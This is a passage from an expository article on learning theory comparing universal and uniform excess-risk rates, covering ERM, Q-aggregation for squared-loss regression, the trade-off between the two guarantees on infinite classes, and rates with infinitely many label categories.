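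Hanneke and Xu report that a proper learner, which must output a rule in H, can achieve a near-exponential rate on the singletons, so the restriction to rules in H does not always explain the gap. One such learner uses the same margin and, when no singleton passes the test, outputs the singleton at a random, very large number. It sometimes rejects the rule with the fewest training errors, which an ERM learner can never do.

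### Can one learner have both guarantees?

The margin that gives the threshold learner its fast universal rate also makes its worst-case excess risk larger than ERM's. If the best threshold is better than "always 0" by slightly less than the margin, the learner usually outputs "always 0" anyway. At 10,000 examples its excess risk can therefore be close to 0.1, while ERM's worst case is of order 0.01.

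In September 2026, Høgsgaard and colleagues studied this kind of conflict for regression with squared loss. The labels are numbers between 0 and 1, and the class contains M functions with values in the same range. For a fixed P, ERM has zero excess risk except with probability at most M·e^(−cn), where c is an eighth of the square of the smallest positive excess risk. Its uniform rate is poor, however, because every learner that outputs one of the M functions, including ERM, has a worst-case excess risk of at least order √(log(M)/n), while averaging several functions can achieve log(M)/n.

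Averaging helps because the squared loss of an average is the average of the squared losses minus the variance of the predictions. In one example, the domain has a single point, the labels are 0 or 1 with mean μ, and the class contains two constant functions, 0 and 1. When μ is close to 1/2, ERM often picks the wrong constant, and its largest expected excess risk is about 0.17/√n. The average of the two constants, 1/2, then has a much lower risk than either.

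Q-aggregation, which Dong Dai, Philippe Rigollet and Tong Zhang proposed in 2012, decides from the data how much to average. It chooses weights that minimise the sum of two quantities: the training loss of the averaged function, and the average of the separate training losses. In the example, if ȳ is the mean of the sampled labels, the weight on the constant 1 is

2ȳ − 1/2,

cut off at 0 and 1. For ȳ near 1/2 it mixes the two constants, and for ȳ ≥ 3/4 it commits fully to the constant 1. Its excess risk is positive only if ȳ misses μ by more than 1/4, which has probability at most e^(−n/8), whatever μ is. At 100 examples that is less than 0.000004.

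Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that Q-aggregation achieves both goals on every finite class. For each P, its excess risk is at most zero except with exponentially small probability. It was already known to have excess risk of at most order log(M/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, uniformly over P. If mixing helps, the mixture beats the best single function by a fixed amount, which leaves room for sampling error. If mixing does not help, the method gives harmful functions a weight of exactly zero once the sample is large.

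Several other methods miss one of the two goals. Some average the predictions made after 0, 1, …, n examples, so the prediction made without data has weight 1/(n + 1). For some fixed distribution P, this alone causes an excess risk of at least 1/(8(n + 1)²). The star estimator, which mixes ERM's choice with one other function, has an expected excess risk of exactly 1/(8n) under one fixed distribution.

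### The trade-off on infinite classes

Høgsgaard and colleagues give an example of an infinite class, similar to the singletons, in which the i-th function predicts 1 at the number i and 1/2 everywhere else. For a suitable family of distributions, one learner has the best uniform rate, 1/n, and another has zero excess risk except with exponentially small probability, but no learner has both properties.

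The proof resembles that of the lower bound for near-exponential rates. Suppose the constant 1/2 is the best prediction, and labels are fair coin flips. By chance, every label at some rarely sampled number i may be 1. A learner with an exponential rate has to ignore this coincidence, because it happens too often. But the same sample is typical of another distribution, under which the label at i is always 1, and there ignoring it is a serious mistake.

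If a learner guarantees a uniform excess risk of order 1/φ(n), then for some distribution P its probability of positive excess risk is at least of order e^(−cn/φ(n)) for infinitely many n. If its uniform rate is 1/√n, its universal guarantee can therefore be no better than about e^(−c√n). If it achieves the best uniform rate, 1/n, the lower bound on its probability of positive excess risk is a constant.

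This trade-off is the best possible. One can train both learners on half of the data and combine their outputs by Q-aggregation on the other half, with a penalty that favours the exponential learner. The strength of the penalty determines the point on the trade-off curve. Treating the two learners equally does not guarantee an exponential rate, because the difference between their outputs may shrink as n grows.

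These results concern squared loss, and the upper bound for infinite classes assumes that the two separate learners exist. Høgsgaard and colleagues do not determine exactly which classes have a trade-off, and they leave classification to future work. For finite classes with yes/no labels, ERM achieves both an exponential universal rate and an optimal uniform rate of √(log(N)/n), where N is the number of rules. The threshold learner with a margin suggests that infinite classes are harder, but it does not prove that every learner has the same trade-off.

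### Other kinds of label

With other kinds of label, the number of rules no longer determines whether ERM is exponentially fast. Høgsgaard and colleagues consider the constant functions 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on under squared loss. ERM picks the constant closest to the mean label in the sample. These constants accumulate only at 0, and the mean label is 0 only if all labels are 0. Otherwise, the best constants are separated from the rest by a fixed distance, so ERM has an exponential rate on this infinite class. For realizable regression with absolute loss, they cite a 2024 result by Idan Attias and colleagues that infinitely many optimal rates are possible.

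Something similar happens with infinitely many categories. In an example of Hanneke and Xu, the domain has two points. All rules agree on the first, and at the second each rule predicts a different whole number. ERM predicts the most frequent label at the second point. Since only finitely many labels can have a probability close to the highest, ERM is exponentially fast for every fixed P, with or without noise. (Hanneke and Xu call this rate uniform, but even without noise the worst-case error is of order 1/n, because P can make the second point rare.)

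They left open the universal rates of ERM with infinitely many categories. Brukhim and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the optimal multiclass rates are now known for uniform guarantees, for universal guarantees, and for guarantees whose constants may depend on only the target or only the distribution of the objects. These rates are for the best learner, which need not be an ERM learner.
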